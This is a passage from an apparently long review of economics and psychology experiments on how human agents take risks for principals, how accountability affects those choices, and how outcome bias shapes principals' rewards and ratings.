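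The follow-up includes treatments in which agents are rewarded before or after the outcome is known, and directly tests whether they choose the better lottery less often when the reward comes after. Loewenfeld planned for 110 agents per treatment in each of two versions, more than three times as many as in each reward condition in Tilburg. In one version, agents make 15 choices for each pair of lotteries and learn after every choice whether they received the bonus. This should help separate what agents expect from what they learn, which the five rounds in Tilburg mixed together. The registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3*, lists the trial as completed at the end of March 2025.

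Even a clear result from this trial would only partly settle the question about Tilburg. Loewenfeld's agents choose between a good and a bad lottery, so the trial tests how well they decide. The Tilburg agents decided how much risk to take, and the right amount depends on the principal's taste for risk.

### Why accountable agents might take less risk

Pollmann and colleagues suggest that accountability narrows the empathy gap, by which they mean agents' mistaken ideas about how much risk other people want. An agent who has to please a principal may think harder about what that person would choose. The first-round averages in both reward conditions were close to the OWN average, which fits this account.

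It is less clear that unaccountable agents were mistaken about what others wanted. Chakravarty and colleagues report in *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?* that people took more risk for an anonymous stranger than they believed the stranger would want. These agents were already ignoring their own guesses, so better guesses would not have helped, but accountability could have given them a reason to follow the guesses they had. The Tilburg agents also completed a task that measured their beliefs, but the 2014 article does not discuss their answers.

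Agents may also be cautious because they don't know what their principal wants. They may expect a large gamble to look reckless and a modest one to offend nobody. This could lead every agent to invest less, including those whose principals would have liked more risk. Principals in REWARD BEFORE can judge only the size of the gamble, so this would also explain why agents in that condition invested less than participants in OWN. The empathy gap does not explain that difference.

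Independent evidence indicates that agents pay attention to what others consider proper. Mukherjee and Tracy (2022) asked impartial observers how agents should choose between risky options for principals, and found that the observers shared norms about this. Agents were more likely to choose the options that fitted those norms. But principals based bonuses on how the gamble turned out, not on whether the agent had followed the norms.

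Or agents may ask what they would do with their own money. That would also bring the average close to OWN, even if agents learned nothing about their principals. The large gender difference gives this idea some support. Most of the decision-makers in the regressions were agents, and they knew nothing about their principals that would justify men investing so much more than women. Their own tastes probably influenced their choices for others, although men and women may also differ in what they think other people want.

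The 2014 investment data cannot separate these explanations. Each student made decisions in only one condition, so the data don't show what agents would have invested for themselves, and principals did not state what they wanted. An experiment that recorded both preferences could test whether accountable agents move toward the principal's preference, toward their own, or toward caution in general.

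Agents may also react differently when they have to give reasons. Pollmann and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Pahlke and colleagues (2012), whose agents became less risk averse when they had to explain their choices in person.

### Did lower risk serve the principals?

The drop in the risky share from 70% in OTHER to 50% in REWARD BEFORE lowered a principal's expected earnings by 3.3 points per round, or about three cents. Principals who dislike risk might gladly accept that loss in exchange for less risk. The CRRA formula roughly estimates what each investment is worth to different principals, measured as the number of guaranteed points they would find equally good.

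| Principal | 70 invested (OTHER) | 57 invested (REWARD AFTER) | 50 invested (REWARD BEFORE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 111.7 | 109.5 | 108.3 |
| Would invest 54, the OWN average | 103.9 | 104.4 | 104.4 |
| Would invest 25 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 100.1 |

These calculations use the average investment for every agent and leave out the fixed payment and any reward. A principal with an average attitude to risk gained only about half a point per round, or half a cent, from accountability, because investments of 50 and 70 were worth nearly the same to them. A cautious principal gained much more, since an investment of 70 was worth less to them than no investment at all, while a risk-neutral principal was worse off with accountability.

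Accountability therefore mattered most to principals whose preferences were far from average. To serve every principal, each agent would have had to learn what their own principal wanted, but the Tilburg principals could only hint at this through rewards.

In an experiment by Casal and colleagues with 192 students in Nuremberg, principals stated how much of 200 tokens they wanted to put into each of four gambles, which ranged from very unfavourable to very favourable. Agents saw these requests but could invest whatever amount they liked. They earned half a token for every token invested, whatever the result, so investing everything was always in their own interest.

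All principals gave their verdict after the outcome. Only some learned which of the four gambles the result came from, which let them compare the agent's investment with their own request. Principals could express disapproval with up to ten points. In half of the groups, these points were symbolic. In the others, each point took away 10% of the agent's earnings and also cost the principal money. The table shows how much more agents invested than their principals had asked for, averaged over the four gambles.

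| | Symbolic disapproval | Costly punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal does not know which gamble it was | 55 tokens too many | 43 tokens too many |
| Principal knows which gamble it was | 58 tokens too many | 6 tokens too many |

Agents came close to following the requests only when principals could both recognise and punish departures. In that group, agents invested an average of 25 tokens in the worst gamble, where principals wanted 21, and 166 in the best one, where principals wanted 154. General caution would not produce this pattern, since these agents took a lot of risk when asked to. They did so under ex-post accountability, where principals already knew whether the gamble had paid off when they judged the agents.

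## How evaluators judge a decision once they know its outcome

An agent who will be judged after the outcome is known has to guess how much luck will affect the judgement. Psychologists studied how evaluators treat luck long before economists ran experiments on the agents. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of risky decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each one.

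In the first of five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

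Every student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even so, across all matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9%.

A difference like this is a bias only if the evaluator knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Otherwise, a death might be a sign that the physician had missed something. Baron and Hershey therefore stated the probabilities, and in a later experiment they replaced the operations with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Luck affected their ratings even when he turned the gamble down, a decision they rated at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would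 have won.

Stating the probabilities also separates outcome bias from hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. People with hindsight bias overestimate how likely an event looked before it happened. They might call the operation reckless because the patient's death now seems to have been much more likely than 8%. Someone with outcome bias can accept the 8% figure and still think less of the decision because the patient died.

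Another experiment tested whether outcomes affect trust. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. Half of the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The classmate drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. The students then said whether they would let the classmate choose again, for various payments. After two wins, 18 students became more willing and one became less willing. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

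For some students, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first. A red card from that deck is a reason to stay with it, and a black card is a reason to switch. The classmate always switched, which was a better decision after a losing black card than after a winning red one. Yet students trusted the classmate less after a loss.

### Knowing that outcomes should not count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

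In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Participants rated the physician's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects are larger than in the original experiment, but their sizes are hard to compare because the designs differ.

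Only 44 of these participants said that they should not take the outcome into account, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others, unlike the Pennsylvania students, thought that the outcome should count. This makes it harder to argue that outcome bias is a mistake people would correct if they noticed it. But some participants may have misread the question, taking "the outcome" to mean the outcomes that a physician can foresee, which do matter to the quality of a decision.

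### What the Tilburg principals paid for

Evaluators who rate imaginary physicians have nothing at stake. In the 2014 experiment in Tilburg, principals paid rewards out of their own money, and the agent they rewarded would usually invest for them again. *Good decision vs. good results* (König-Kersting, Pollmann and colleagues, 2020) uses data from that experiment to study the 67 principals.

| When the principal chose the reward | Average reward if the investment succeeded | Average reward if it failed |
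|---|---|---|
| After the draw | 28.8 points | 10.5 points |
| Before the draw | 18.7 points | 18.9 points |

The second row is a check because those principals did not know the result of the draw, so it could not have affected what they paid. Principals who knew the outcome paid almost three times as much after a success as after a failure. They had also seen the investment, so any who only wanted to encourage better investments had no reason to pay for luck.

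These rewards gave agents an incentive to take risk. After a success, the reward rose by an average of 0.46 points for each extra point that the agent had invested. After a failure, it did not depend significantly on the investment. An investment succeeds one time in three, so each extra point raised the agent's expected reward by about

(1/3 × 0.46) + (2/3 × 0) ≈ 0.15 points

An agent who invested all 100 points instead of 50 could therefore expect to earn about 7.7 more points per round. The principal could expect to gain only 0.167 points from each extra point invested, before paying the reward. The principal would thus give the agent almost all of the average gain but bear all of the possible loss.

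In effect, the principals had created limited liability, and they gave the agent about 18% of the 2.5 points they earned on each point risked successfully. Füllbrunn and Luhan's managers took much more risk under such an arrangement, but they knew their fee in advance. The Tilburg agents had to learn how they would be paid over five rounds, in which they had fewer than two successes on average.

The estimate of 0.15 is also uncertain, because it treats the effect of investment after a failure as exactly zero. Failures are twice as common as successes, so if the reward fell by 0.23 points for each extra point lost, the incentive would disappear. The agents also chose their own investments, so some of the link between investment and reward could reflect differences between pairs.

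Principals who chose the reward before the draw gave about 19 points on average, and the amount invested had no significant overall effect on the reward. At very low investments, the reward rose as the agent invested more. Principals therefore did not punish risk, so the actual rewards do not explain why agents in this condition invested less than unaccountable agents. The accountable agents may have expected principals to punish risk.

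### Success excuses disobedience

König-Kersting and colleagues doubted that principals paid more after a win because they wanted to share the money. A large failed investment leaves the principal with less money than a small one, so principals who shared whatever was left should have paid less after a large failure. The rewards showed no such pattern, but they averaged only 10.5 points after a failure, so they had little room to fall further.

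To rule out sharing, König-Kersting and colleagues asked 297 people online to imagine that a financial adviser was investing $10,000 for them. The adviser put either $1,500 or $8,500 into a risky asset with the same odds as in Tilburg. Some participants learned that the investment had succeeded, some learned that it had failed, and others learned nothing about the outcome. Those who knew the outcome rated their satisfaction with the decision and with the outcome separately.

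Participants who did not know the outcome preferred the cautious decision, rating it 4.39 on a seven-point scale and the risky one 2.39. Those who knew the outcome were more satisfied with the same decision when it had succeeded than when it had failed, even though they could express their pleasure or disappointment with the result separately. Participants and advisers could not give each other money, so sharing money cannot explain this difference.

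Compared with the ratings of participants who did not know the outcome, success raised satisfaction with the decision by more than failure lowered it. For the cautious investment, ratings after a failure did not differ significantly from ratings without an outcome. The Tilburg rewards followed a similar pattern. Compared with rewards chosen before the draw, they were about 10 points higher after a success and about 8 points lower after a failure, but the difference between these two effects was not significant.

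Principals who never said what they wanted might have decided only after seeing the result. In a third experiment, with 324 participants in Heidelberg, principals therefore began by asking for one of five investment strategies, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth". Agents then invested up to €10 for them. Each principal saw the original request, the amount invested and the outcome, then judged the decision by sending one of four messages, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

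Agents who ignored the request but got lucky received an average rating of 1.1, where zero is neutral, while those who followed it but got unlucky received only 0.6. Following the request significantly affected satisfaction only when the investment failed. Even agents who ignored the request and lost money received a roughly neutral −0.2.

The strategies were verbal, so an agent could honestly misunderstand a request. König-Kersting and colleagues counted an investment as following the request if it fell within the range the principal had earlier linked to the requested strategy, but they did not tell principals whether it did. Some principals may therefore have given a disobedient agent the benefit of the doubt, but that can't explain why the disobedient agent did better than the obedient one.

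### When the outcome is evidence

Outside the laboratory, evaluators seldom see everything that an agent knew and did, so it can be rational for them to use the outcome. Suppose that careful work fails 5% of the time and careless work fails 20% of the time. An evaluator cannot see how an agent worked and initially considers care and carelessness equally likely. Among 100 careful and 100 careless agents, there would be 5 careful failures and 20 careless ones. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause in light of new evidence, the probability that an agent who failed was careless is

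(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.80

The failure raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 80%. A success lowers it only to 46%, because most careless work succeeds too. If 90% of agents are careful, rather than half, a failure raises the probability from 10% to 31%, so the agent is still more likely to have been unlucky than careless.

Now suppose the evaluator watched the agent work carefully. The probability of carelessness was zero before the failure and is still zero afterward, because the outcome adds no information about a choice the evaluator has already observed.

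Economists call a general form of this argument the informativeness principle, which Bengt Holmström set out in 1979. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) explain in *Why Blame?* that the best contract makes an agent's pay depend only on signals that carry information about the agent's actions that affect the principal's payoff. In the example with hidden work, failure is such a signal because it is four times as likely after carelessness as after care. In Tilburg, the principal could see the investment, and the odds of the draw were the same whatever the agent did. The rewards should not have depended on the draw, because it was not informative.

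But a contract can rationally punish an agent whom everyone knows to be blameless. Suppose that taking care costs the agent effort worth €3, and that the principal offers a bonus of b euros for success. If the agent cares only about average earnings, care is worthwhile when

0.95b − 3 ≥ 0.80b

which requires a bonus of at least €20. With that bonus in place, every agent takes care, and the principal can work this out. One careful agent in 20 will still fail and lose the €20. If the principal decided to pay the bonus anyway, because the failure was obviously bad luck, agents would no longer have a reason to take care. Gurdal and colleagues argue that some apparently unjustified blame serves this purpose.

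Paying for results can therefore make sense even when rating a decision by its result does not. The writer Brian Tomasik argues in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (2013) that judging by outcomes is sometimes the best way to improve performance. But when evaluators already know a lot about the odds, or cannot rely on repeated trial and error, he argues that they should instead ask whether someone chose the option with the highest expected value at the time.

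### Explanations for paying for luck

The incentive argument does not directly apply to the experiments, because principals could not commit to a contract before the agent chose. Gurdal and colleagues propose that people carry over a habit from situations where effort is hidden. They tested this with 554 students, using a design that ruled out several simpler explanations.

An agent chose between a lottery and a sure amount for a principal. Everyone then watched the roll of a four-sided die that determined the lottery's outcome, even if the agent had chosen the sure amount. In the main version, the principal could afterwards divide up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and another agent selected at random. Principals could not keep any of it, so they had no financial reason to give less.

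When the agent had chosen the lottery, principals gave the agent $4.42 more after a win than after a loss, allowing for the principal's own payoff and the quality of the choice. When the agent had chosen the sure amount, the lottery's result did not affect the principal's earnings, yet principals gave the agent $1.67 less if the lottery would have won. They gave more to the other agent in those cases, so they were not just taking out their disappointment on everyone. In two further versions, principals paid out of their own pockets, and the difference after a safe choice shrank to $0.79 when each dollar given cost the principal a dollar and to $1.07 when it cost a third of that.

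Gurdal and colleagues suggest that principals reacted as though the agent could have researched the lottery and had not tried hard enough. *Why Blame?*, a University of Melbourne summary of their work, explains that in everyday life, a risky venture that pays $30 instead of nothing was probably more promising than it first appeared, so an agent who passed it up may not have paid enough attention. That reasoning is sensible in business, but not when the roll of a die decides the outcome.

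Their model also predicts the ratio of the payment for choosing a lottery that wins to the payment for avoiding a lottery that would have lost. If the probability of winning is p, this ratio should be (1 − p)/p, so it should fall from 3 for a lottery that wins a quarter of the time to 1/3 for one that wins three quarters of the time. The observed ratio did fall as p rose, but by less than predicted, staying between roughly 0.8 and 1.8.

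König-Kersting and colleagues found that good luck had a larger effect than bad luck, which is also hard to explain by blame. Gurdal and colleagues could not separate blame after a bad outcome from praise after a good one, because they did not measure what principals would have paid without knowing the outcome. König-Kersting and colleagues did have such a comparison and doubt that blame is the main cause when financial agents are involved.

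Although outcome bias distorted their judgement, principals also took the agent's choice into account. In the main version of the experiment, Gurdal and colleagues found that principals paid about 50 cents more for each dollar by which the agent's choice improved their expected payoff.

Baron and Hershey had proposed a broader overgeneralisation, in which people learn to judge decisions by their results, because bad results often do come from bad decisions, and keep doing so where the rule no longer applies. Some participants defended the rule when asked about it. Others treated luck as a personal trait, and one thought a good outcome showed that a physician "has good luck with his decisions".

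Baron and Hershey also considered whether an outcome draws attention to some arguments at the expense of others. A death on the operating table brings the risk of death to mind, even for an evaluator who tries to ignore the result. They asked 41 students to rate the importance of the arguments for and against each decision. When a physician had decided to operate, students gave more weight to the arguments for operating if the operation had succeeded. But the outcome had no such effect when the patient had made the decision, or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. Students' ratings of the decisions themselves showed outcome bias in all these cases, so attention can explain only part of the bias.

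### What biased ratings do to the agents' choices

Gillenkirch and Velthuis (2023), in *Delegated risk‑taking, accountability, and outcome bias*, studied both principals and agents in three experiments. Each principal first chose between a low-risk and a high-risk option with the same average payoff. The agent learned which type the principal had chosen, then chose between two similar options on the principal's behalf. After seeing the outcome, the principal rated the agent from 1 to 7. Each session had 12 principals and 12 agents, who changed partners after each of 12 rounds.

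The options had equal average payoffs, so only a principal's stated preference indicated which was better for the principal. Gillenkirch and Velthuis could therefore count the choices that followed this preference.

In the first two experiments, principals saw both the agent's choice and the outcome. Some also saw a ranking of all the principals' outcomes. The table's third column shows how much higher principals rated an agent for following their preference, and the fourth shows how much higher they rated an agent after an above-average outcome than after a below-average one.

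| Experiment and condition | Preference-following choices | Rating gain for following | Rating gain for a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no ratings | 66.7% | – | – |
| 1: ratings do not affect pay, no ranking | 75.7% | 1.15 | 1.72 |
| 1: ratings do not affect pay, ranking | 66.0% | 1.09 | 1.71 |
| 2: ratings set pay, no ranking | 76.1% | 0.38 | 1.78 |
| 2: ratings set pay, ranking | 56.5% | 0.14 | 2.64 |

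In the first experiment, with 214 participants, ratings raised the share of choices that followed the principal's preferences from 66.7% to 75.7%, even though the ratings did not affect the agent's pay and depended more on the outcome than on the choice. Biased evaluation was therefore better for principals than no evaluation, at least when principals could see only their own results.

The ranking eliminated this improvement. It had almost no effect on how principals rated agents, so a change in outcome bias cannot explain this. Agents also saw the ranking, and they switched to the high-risk option more often. They may have wanted their principals to do better than the others.

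In the second experiment, with 144 participants, an agent's pay depended on how their average rating compared with those of 11 other agents. The best-rated agent earned €20 for this part and the four worst-rated earned nothing. Principals now gave agents very little credit for following their preferences. When principals also saw the ranking, the effect of the outcome on their ratings grew by about half, and the share of choices that followed principals' preferences fell from 76.1% to 56.5%. Pay depended on ratings whether or not principals saw the ranking, so the introduction of pay does not explain this fall.

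The fall was largest when agent and principal had different risk preferences. These agents followed the principal's preference in 70.2% of their choices without the ranking, but in only 38.6% with it. Agents who shared their principal's preference could follow it just by choosing what they liked, and they still followed it in 73.0% of their choices.

Outcome bias explains only part of this drop of almost 20 percentage points. Agents were more likely to follow a principal's preference when earlier principals had rewarded them for doing so, and such feedback was weaker with the ranking. But Gillenkirch and Velthuis found that the ranking still had an effect after they accounted for feedback. Agents also responded to the ranking in the first experiment, where outcome bias did not increase.

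In the third experiment, with 143 participants, ratings again set the agents' pay, but principals saw only the outcome, so they now had a good reason to use it. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 40 points. Payoffs between 16 and 24 were more likely if the agent had chosen low risk, and all others were more likely if the agent had chosen high risk. A principal who wanted high risk should therefore have treated both very bad and very good payoffs as signs that the agent had followed their preference.

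The ratings did not reflect this Bayesian inference. Without the ranking, principals gave average ratings of 2.47 for low payoffs, 4.58 for middling ones and 5.72 for high ones. The pattern was almost the same for principals who wanted low risk and those who wanted high risk. The share of choices that followed preferences was 62.5% without the ranking and 66.9% with it, which is not a significant difference.

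We can't tell from these ratings what principals believed. Gillenkirch and Velthuis told them only that 1 was the worst rating and 7 the best, so a principal could have guessed correctly that the agent had followed their preference and still given a low rating out of disappointment. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2021) studied beliefs directly in *By chance or by choice?*. Their decision-makers could pay more for an investment that was more likely to produce a good result for the group. Other people saw only the result, and their judgements of whether it came from luck or choice were biased.

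Gillenkirch and Velthuis ran the first of their three experiments online and the other two in a laboratory, so pay alone may not explain why the credit principals gave for following their preferences differed between experiments. Outcome bias also pushes agents in different directions depending on the setting. It rewarded larger investments in Tilburg, while Lerer's agents became more cautious when they expected fines after the outcome.

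### Ways to reduce outcome bias

Telling evaluators to ignore the outcome does not seem to be enough. In both medical experiments, people who thought that outcomes should not count still showed the bias. Asking separate questions about the decision and the result did not remove it from the ratings of financial advisers, and in Heidelberg, reminding principals of their own request did not remove it either.

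The most direct remedy is to have evaluators rate the decision before they learn the outcome. The principals in Tilburg who chose rewards before the draw could not reward luck. Participants who rated an adviser without knowing the result still rated a cautious decision very differently from a risky one. However, early judgement removes only the influence of luck. The early rewards in Tilburg barely depended on the investment, so agents could learn little from them about what the principals wanted.

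Evaluators sometimes learn the outcome before giving a final verdict. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested whether drawing attention to intentions beforehand would reduce outcome bias. Participants judged a person whose fair intentions had led to a bad result, a person whose selfish intentions had led to a good result, or both people side by side. Side-by-side comparison made participants give more weight to outcomes, although the researchers had expected it to reduce the bias. Emphasising the intentions before participants learned the outcomes reduced the bias among those comparing two people.

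This is close to asking people for a rating before they learn the outcome, but it doesn't test whether they stick to a rating they have already given. One of the four researchers was Francesca Gino, whose other work has faced questions about its data. On the website Many Co-Authors, the other three state that Gino did not collect the data for any of the paper's experiments, and that Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all of it.

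Comparison with other people increased outcome bias in these experiments. Gillenkirch and Velthuis found that the ranking did so in their second experiment when ratings set pay. They suggest leaving other people's outcomes out of evaluations when those outcomes carry no information about the decision. In some jobs, they do carry information. If every fund manager loses money in the same market crash, comparing managers helps separate the effect of the crash from the effect of their decisions. In the experiment, each principal's luck was independent of everyone else's, so the ranking could not help separate luck from decisions.

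When the outcome is already known, Baron and Hershey recommend reanalysing the decision from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) applies this to case reviews, and advises reviewers to consider what information was available when someone made a decision and ask how the person reached it. It also suggests asking about different scenarios to find out whether someone is relying on a rule only because it worked in the past.

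All of these remedies require a record of the decision. The principals in Gillenkirch and Velthuis's third experiment saw only the payoff, so hiding it would have left them with nothing to rate. An organisation in that position would first have to record what its agents chose and what they knew at the time.

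## Having to explain risky choices

A principal who has a record of a decision can also ask the agent to explain it, which the Tilburg principals could not do. An agent who expects questions needs both an option the principal will accept and a reason for choosing it. If the agent can't think of a good reason for being cautious, expecting questions may lead the agent to take more risk instead of less.

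Vieider's *Separating real incentives and accountability* (2011) also reports that having to explain choices affects them differently from real payments. When participants expected to have to justify their choices, describing the same options as gains or as losses changed those choices less. Real payments did not change the size of this effect.

### Explanation and loss aversion

In *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, Vieider (2009) studied people who made risky choices for themselves. Those who expected to have to justify their choices were less loss averse, which Vieider attributes to their extra mental effort.

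*Risk-taking for others under accountability* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2012) found the same effect when people chose for others. Each participant made risky choices for themselves and a passive recipient, who received the same payoff. The riskier and safer options had equal average payoffs. Participants who had to justify their choices to the recipient were less loss averse, which means they took more risk in gambles that could end in either a gain or a loss. *Exploring decision-making* (Lukas, Neubert and Schöndube, 2024) notes that having to justify choices left other parts of people's attitudes to risk unchanged, so it did not affect their choices in gambles with only gains or only losses.

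A simple calculation shows why the effect would appear only in mixed gambles. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning €15 or losing €10, an average gain of €2.50. Someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains values it at

(0.5 × 15) − (0.5 × 2 × 10) = −2.5

and turns it down. If having to explain the choice lowers that weight from 2 to 1.4, the value becomes +0.5 and the same person accepts. When every possible result is a gain, the weight on losses never enters the calculation. When every result is a loss, it multiplies all of them equally and can't change which option is better.

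Pahlke and colleagues present their result as a way to correct a bias. This is persuasive when loss aversion leads an agent to turn down a gamble as favourable as the one above. In their own gambles, however, the cautious choice earned just as much on average, and a recipient who hated losses might have preferred it, so the argument is less persuasive there.

Being responsible for someone else has a different effect when nobody asks for an explanation. Pahlke (2011), in *Four Essays on Risk, Incentives, and Markets*, describes a companion experiment in which the decision-maker and recipient again received the same payoff. When the odds were moderate, people deciding for a recipient as well as themselves took less risk over gains and more over losses than people deciding only for themselves. In a follow-up, they were more cautious when a gain was likely and more willing to gamble when it was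 unlikely. Responsibility thus exaggerated the usual patterns of choice under risk rather than weakening them, as an empathy gap would have.

### Managers paid in stock options

In those experiments, decision-makers gained and lost as much as their recipients. Lefebvre and Vieider instead studied agents whose pay gave them a reason to act against their principals' interests. They put 78 students in Lyon into groups of six. Each student managed a company with a starting value of €100 and held one share in each of the other five companies. In each of 15 periods, each student invested the company's entire value in either a volatile or a stable investment. The stable investment always had the higher average return.

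Managers received stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at today's price. If the price rises, the manager can buy at the old price, sell at the new one and keep the difference. If it falls, the manager leaves the options unused and loses nothing, so options are a form of limited liability. The table shows one of the 15 choices for a manager who receives five options at a share price of €1 and cashes them in at the first opportunity. The last column shows what the manager would gain or lose by owning five shares instead.

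| Investment and result | Probability | Company value | Gain on five options | Gain on five shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile: success | 20% | €140 | €2.00 | €2.00 |
| Volatile: failure | 80% | €92 | €0.00 | −€0.40 |
| Volatile: average | | €101.60 | €0.40 | €0.08 |
| Stable: success | 50% | €108 | €0.40 | €0.40 |
| Stable: failure | 50% | €96 | €0.00 | −€0.20 |
| Stable: average | | €102.00 | €0.20 | €0.10 |

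The volatile investment leaves the company 40 cents worse off on average than the stable one, but it doubles the manager's expected earnings from the options. It had the higher expected payoff for the manager in 14 of the 15 choices. Always taking the stable investment would leave the company worth about €139 on average, compared with about €112 if it always took the volatile one.

A manager who owns shares loses money when the company does, which removes most of this conflict. In a 2010 version of their paper, Lefebvre and Vieider compared stock options with long-term share ownership and found that managers took fewer bad risks when they owned shares. Having to explain their choices appeared to restrain managers even more, and combining the two looked most promising. Managers who owned shares still gambled sometimes, which Lefebvre and Vieider attribute partly to people giving too much weight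 to small chances of a large gain.

Managers who had to explain themselves gave their names at the start. They knew the experimenters would draw one manager from each group of six at the end. The other five would receive a summary of that manager's choices and results, go to a separate room to ask about the reasons, and vote on whether they approved. The vote had no consequences. In the comparison group, nobody could trace a choice to the person who made it.

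The 48 unaccountable managers chose the volatile investment 49% of the time, and the 30 accountable managers chose it 34% of the time. The accountable group happened to include slightly more risk-averse people, but the difference was still about 14 percentage points after Lefebvre and Vieider allowed for this and for age, gender and field of study.

Unaccountable managers took more risk as they cashed in more gains, while accountable managers took slightly less. Lefebvre and Vieider suggest that once accountable managers had earned a satisfactory amount, they stopped taking risks that were hard to justify.

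However, the prospect of explaining may not be what changed the managers' choices. Accountable managers also lost their anonymity, and Lefebvre and Vieider suggest that shame played a part. The meeting took place after all the results were in, so the managers faced process accountability after the outcome. Averaged over the 15 choices, the volatile investment had a 69% chance of losing money and the stable one had a 33% chance. A manager who only wanted fewer losses to explain would therefore have made the same choices as one who cared about the shareholders' average return.

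Most of the meetings were short and ended in approval. The exception was a manager who had taken considerable risks and finished with a very low share price. Shareholders repeatedly asked why he had chosen investments with lower average returns, then voted against him. He had both decided badly and lost money, so outcome bias may have contributed to the vote.

The benefit to shareholders was modest. If the shift from 49% to 34% was spread evenly over the periods, it would have added about €4 to a company's expected final value. Accountable managers earned €11 on average and unaccountable managers earned €19, but earnings varied so much that the size of this gap is uncertain. Lefebvre and Vieider acknowledge that higher share values did not make up for the lower pay, so the students as a group would have earned more by gambling. This is partly due to the design, in which the students held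 only five of each company's 100 shares.

### Defensible choices and good choices

Having to explain their choices made people take more risk in one experiment and less in the other. Agents may move toward choices they can defend, which would explain both results. It is hard to justify turning down a favourable gamble just because it might end in a loss, or to tell shareholders that a bad investment was worthwhile because it made the manager's options more valuable.

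The Lyon experiment is a weak test of this idea because the stable investment was both safer and better for shareholders. Lukas and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with 360 students in Hannover. Agents chose between a standard project and a "visionary" one, which had a higher average return but could lose money for the principal. Agents received a share of any positive return and bore none of the losses. Some agents had to justify their choice, others only a low return, and others only a loss.

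Agents who had to explain their choices chose the visionary project less often, even though it was best for the principal. Lukas and colleagues had predicted this with a model in which explaining a bad result is unpleasant, and the agent subtracts the expected unpleasantness from the expected bonus.

For example, suppose the standard project returns 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the visionary project returns −40 or 180. The visionary project has the higher average return, 70 instead of 50. An agent who receives 10% of any positive return can expect a bonus of 5 from the standard project and 9 from the visionary one. Now suppose the agent must explain any loss and would pay 10 to avoid doing so. The visionary project has a 50% chance of a loss, so it is worth only

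9 − (0.5 × 10) = 4

to the agent, who now prefers the standard project. Raising the agent's share of the visionary project's gains to 12% would reverse the choice again, because the project would then be worth 5.8. So would a recommendation from the principal that made a loss less unpleasant to explain, for example by reducing its cost to the agent from 10 to 6.

Lukas and colleagues found that both remedies encouraged agents to choose the visionary project but only partly offset the effect of having to explain. When principals recommended this project, agents followed the advice most often if they had to justify the decision itself, and less often if they had to explain only poor results. An agent can cite the recommendation to defend a decision, but it may be less helpful in explaining a loss.

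These results suggest that a choice is defensible if it would be easy to explain after going wrong, even if another choice would be better for the principal. They are harder to reconcile with the greater risk-taking that Pahlke and colleagues found. The results may differ because the decision-makers in Pahlke's study shared every loss with the recipient, whereas the Hannover agents risked only the principal's money. No experiment has varied only whether decision-makers share the losses, so this explanation is still a guess.

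*Risky Choices on Behalf of Others* (Demnitz, 2020) used written explanations instead of a meeting. In the first experiment, 330 students chose crops for themselves or for another participant. A safe crop always earned $100, while a risky crop earned $200 in a normal season and lost $100 in a drought. The risky crop was better on average when the probability of drought was below one third. Half of the students had to justify 12 of their 46 choices in up to 50 words each, and they believed another participant would read their explanations. The results supported none of Demnitz's three hypotheses about how people choose for others, but the pandemic had stopped the experiment at about 65% of the planned number of participants.

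In the second experiment, students decided whether to pay for salt on the roads or risk a larger loss if the roads froze. Demnitz concludes that accountability made people less cautious when they decided for strangers. In earlier studies of the salting task, people salted too rarely to keep average costs down. Less caution would make that error worse, so this result counts against the idea that having to explain a choice corrects whatever mistake people tend to make.

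Choices between ordinary products show more directly that people can prefer an option because it is easy to justify. Suppose an investor can't decide between fund A, which is safer, and fund B, which pays more. Now suppose there is also a third fund, a decoy, that is riskier than A and pays less, but is still safer than B. Nobody should want the decoy, but it makes people more likely to choose A, because A is safer and pays more than the decoy, whereas B only pays more. *Intuitive Politicians or Unintuitive Penitents?* cites several studies in which this decoy effect grew when people expected to justify their choices. As *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* explains, people who struggle to choose between A and B can at least say that A is clearly better than the decoy. That sounds like a reason to choose A, but it doesn't show that A is better than B.

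*Intuitive Politicians or Unintuitive Penitents?* reports two experiments in which the decoy effect disappeared when the researchers made people think about future regret. People seem able to examine a choice more carefully even when they don't have to defend it to anyone.

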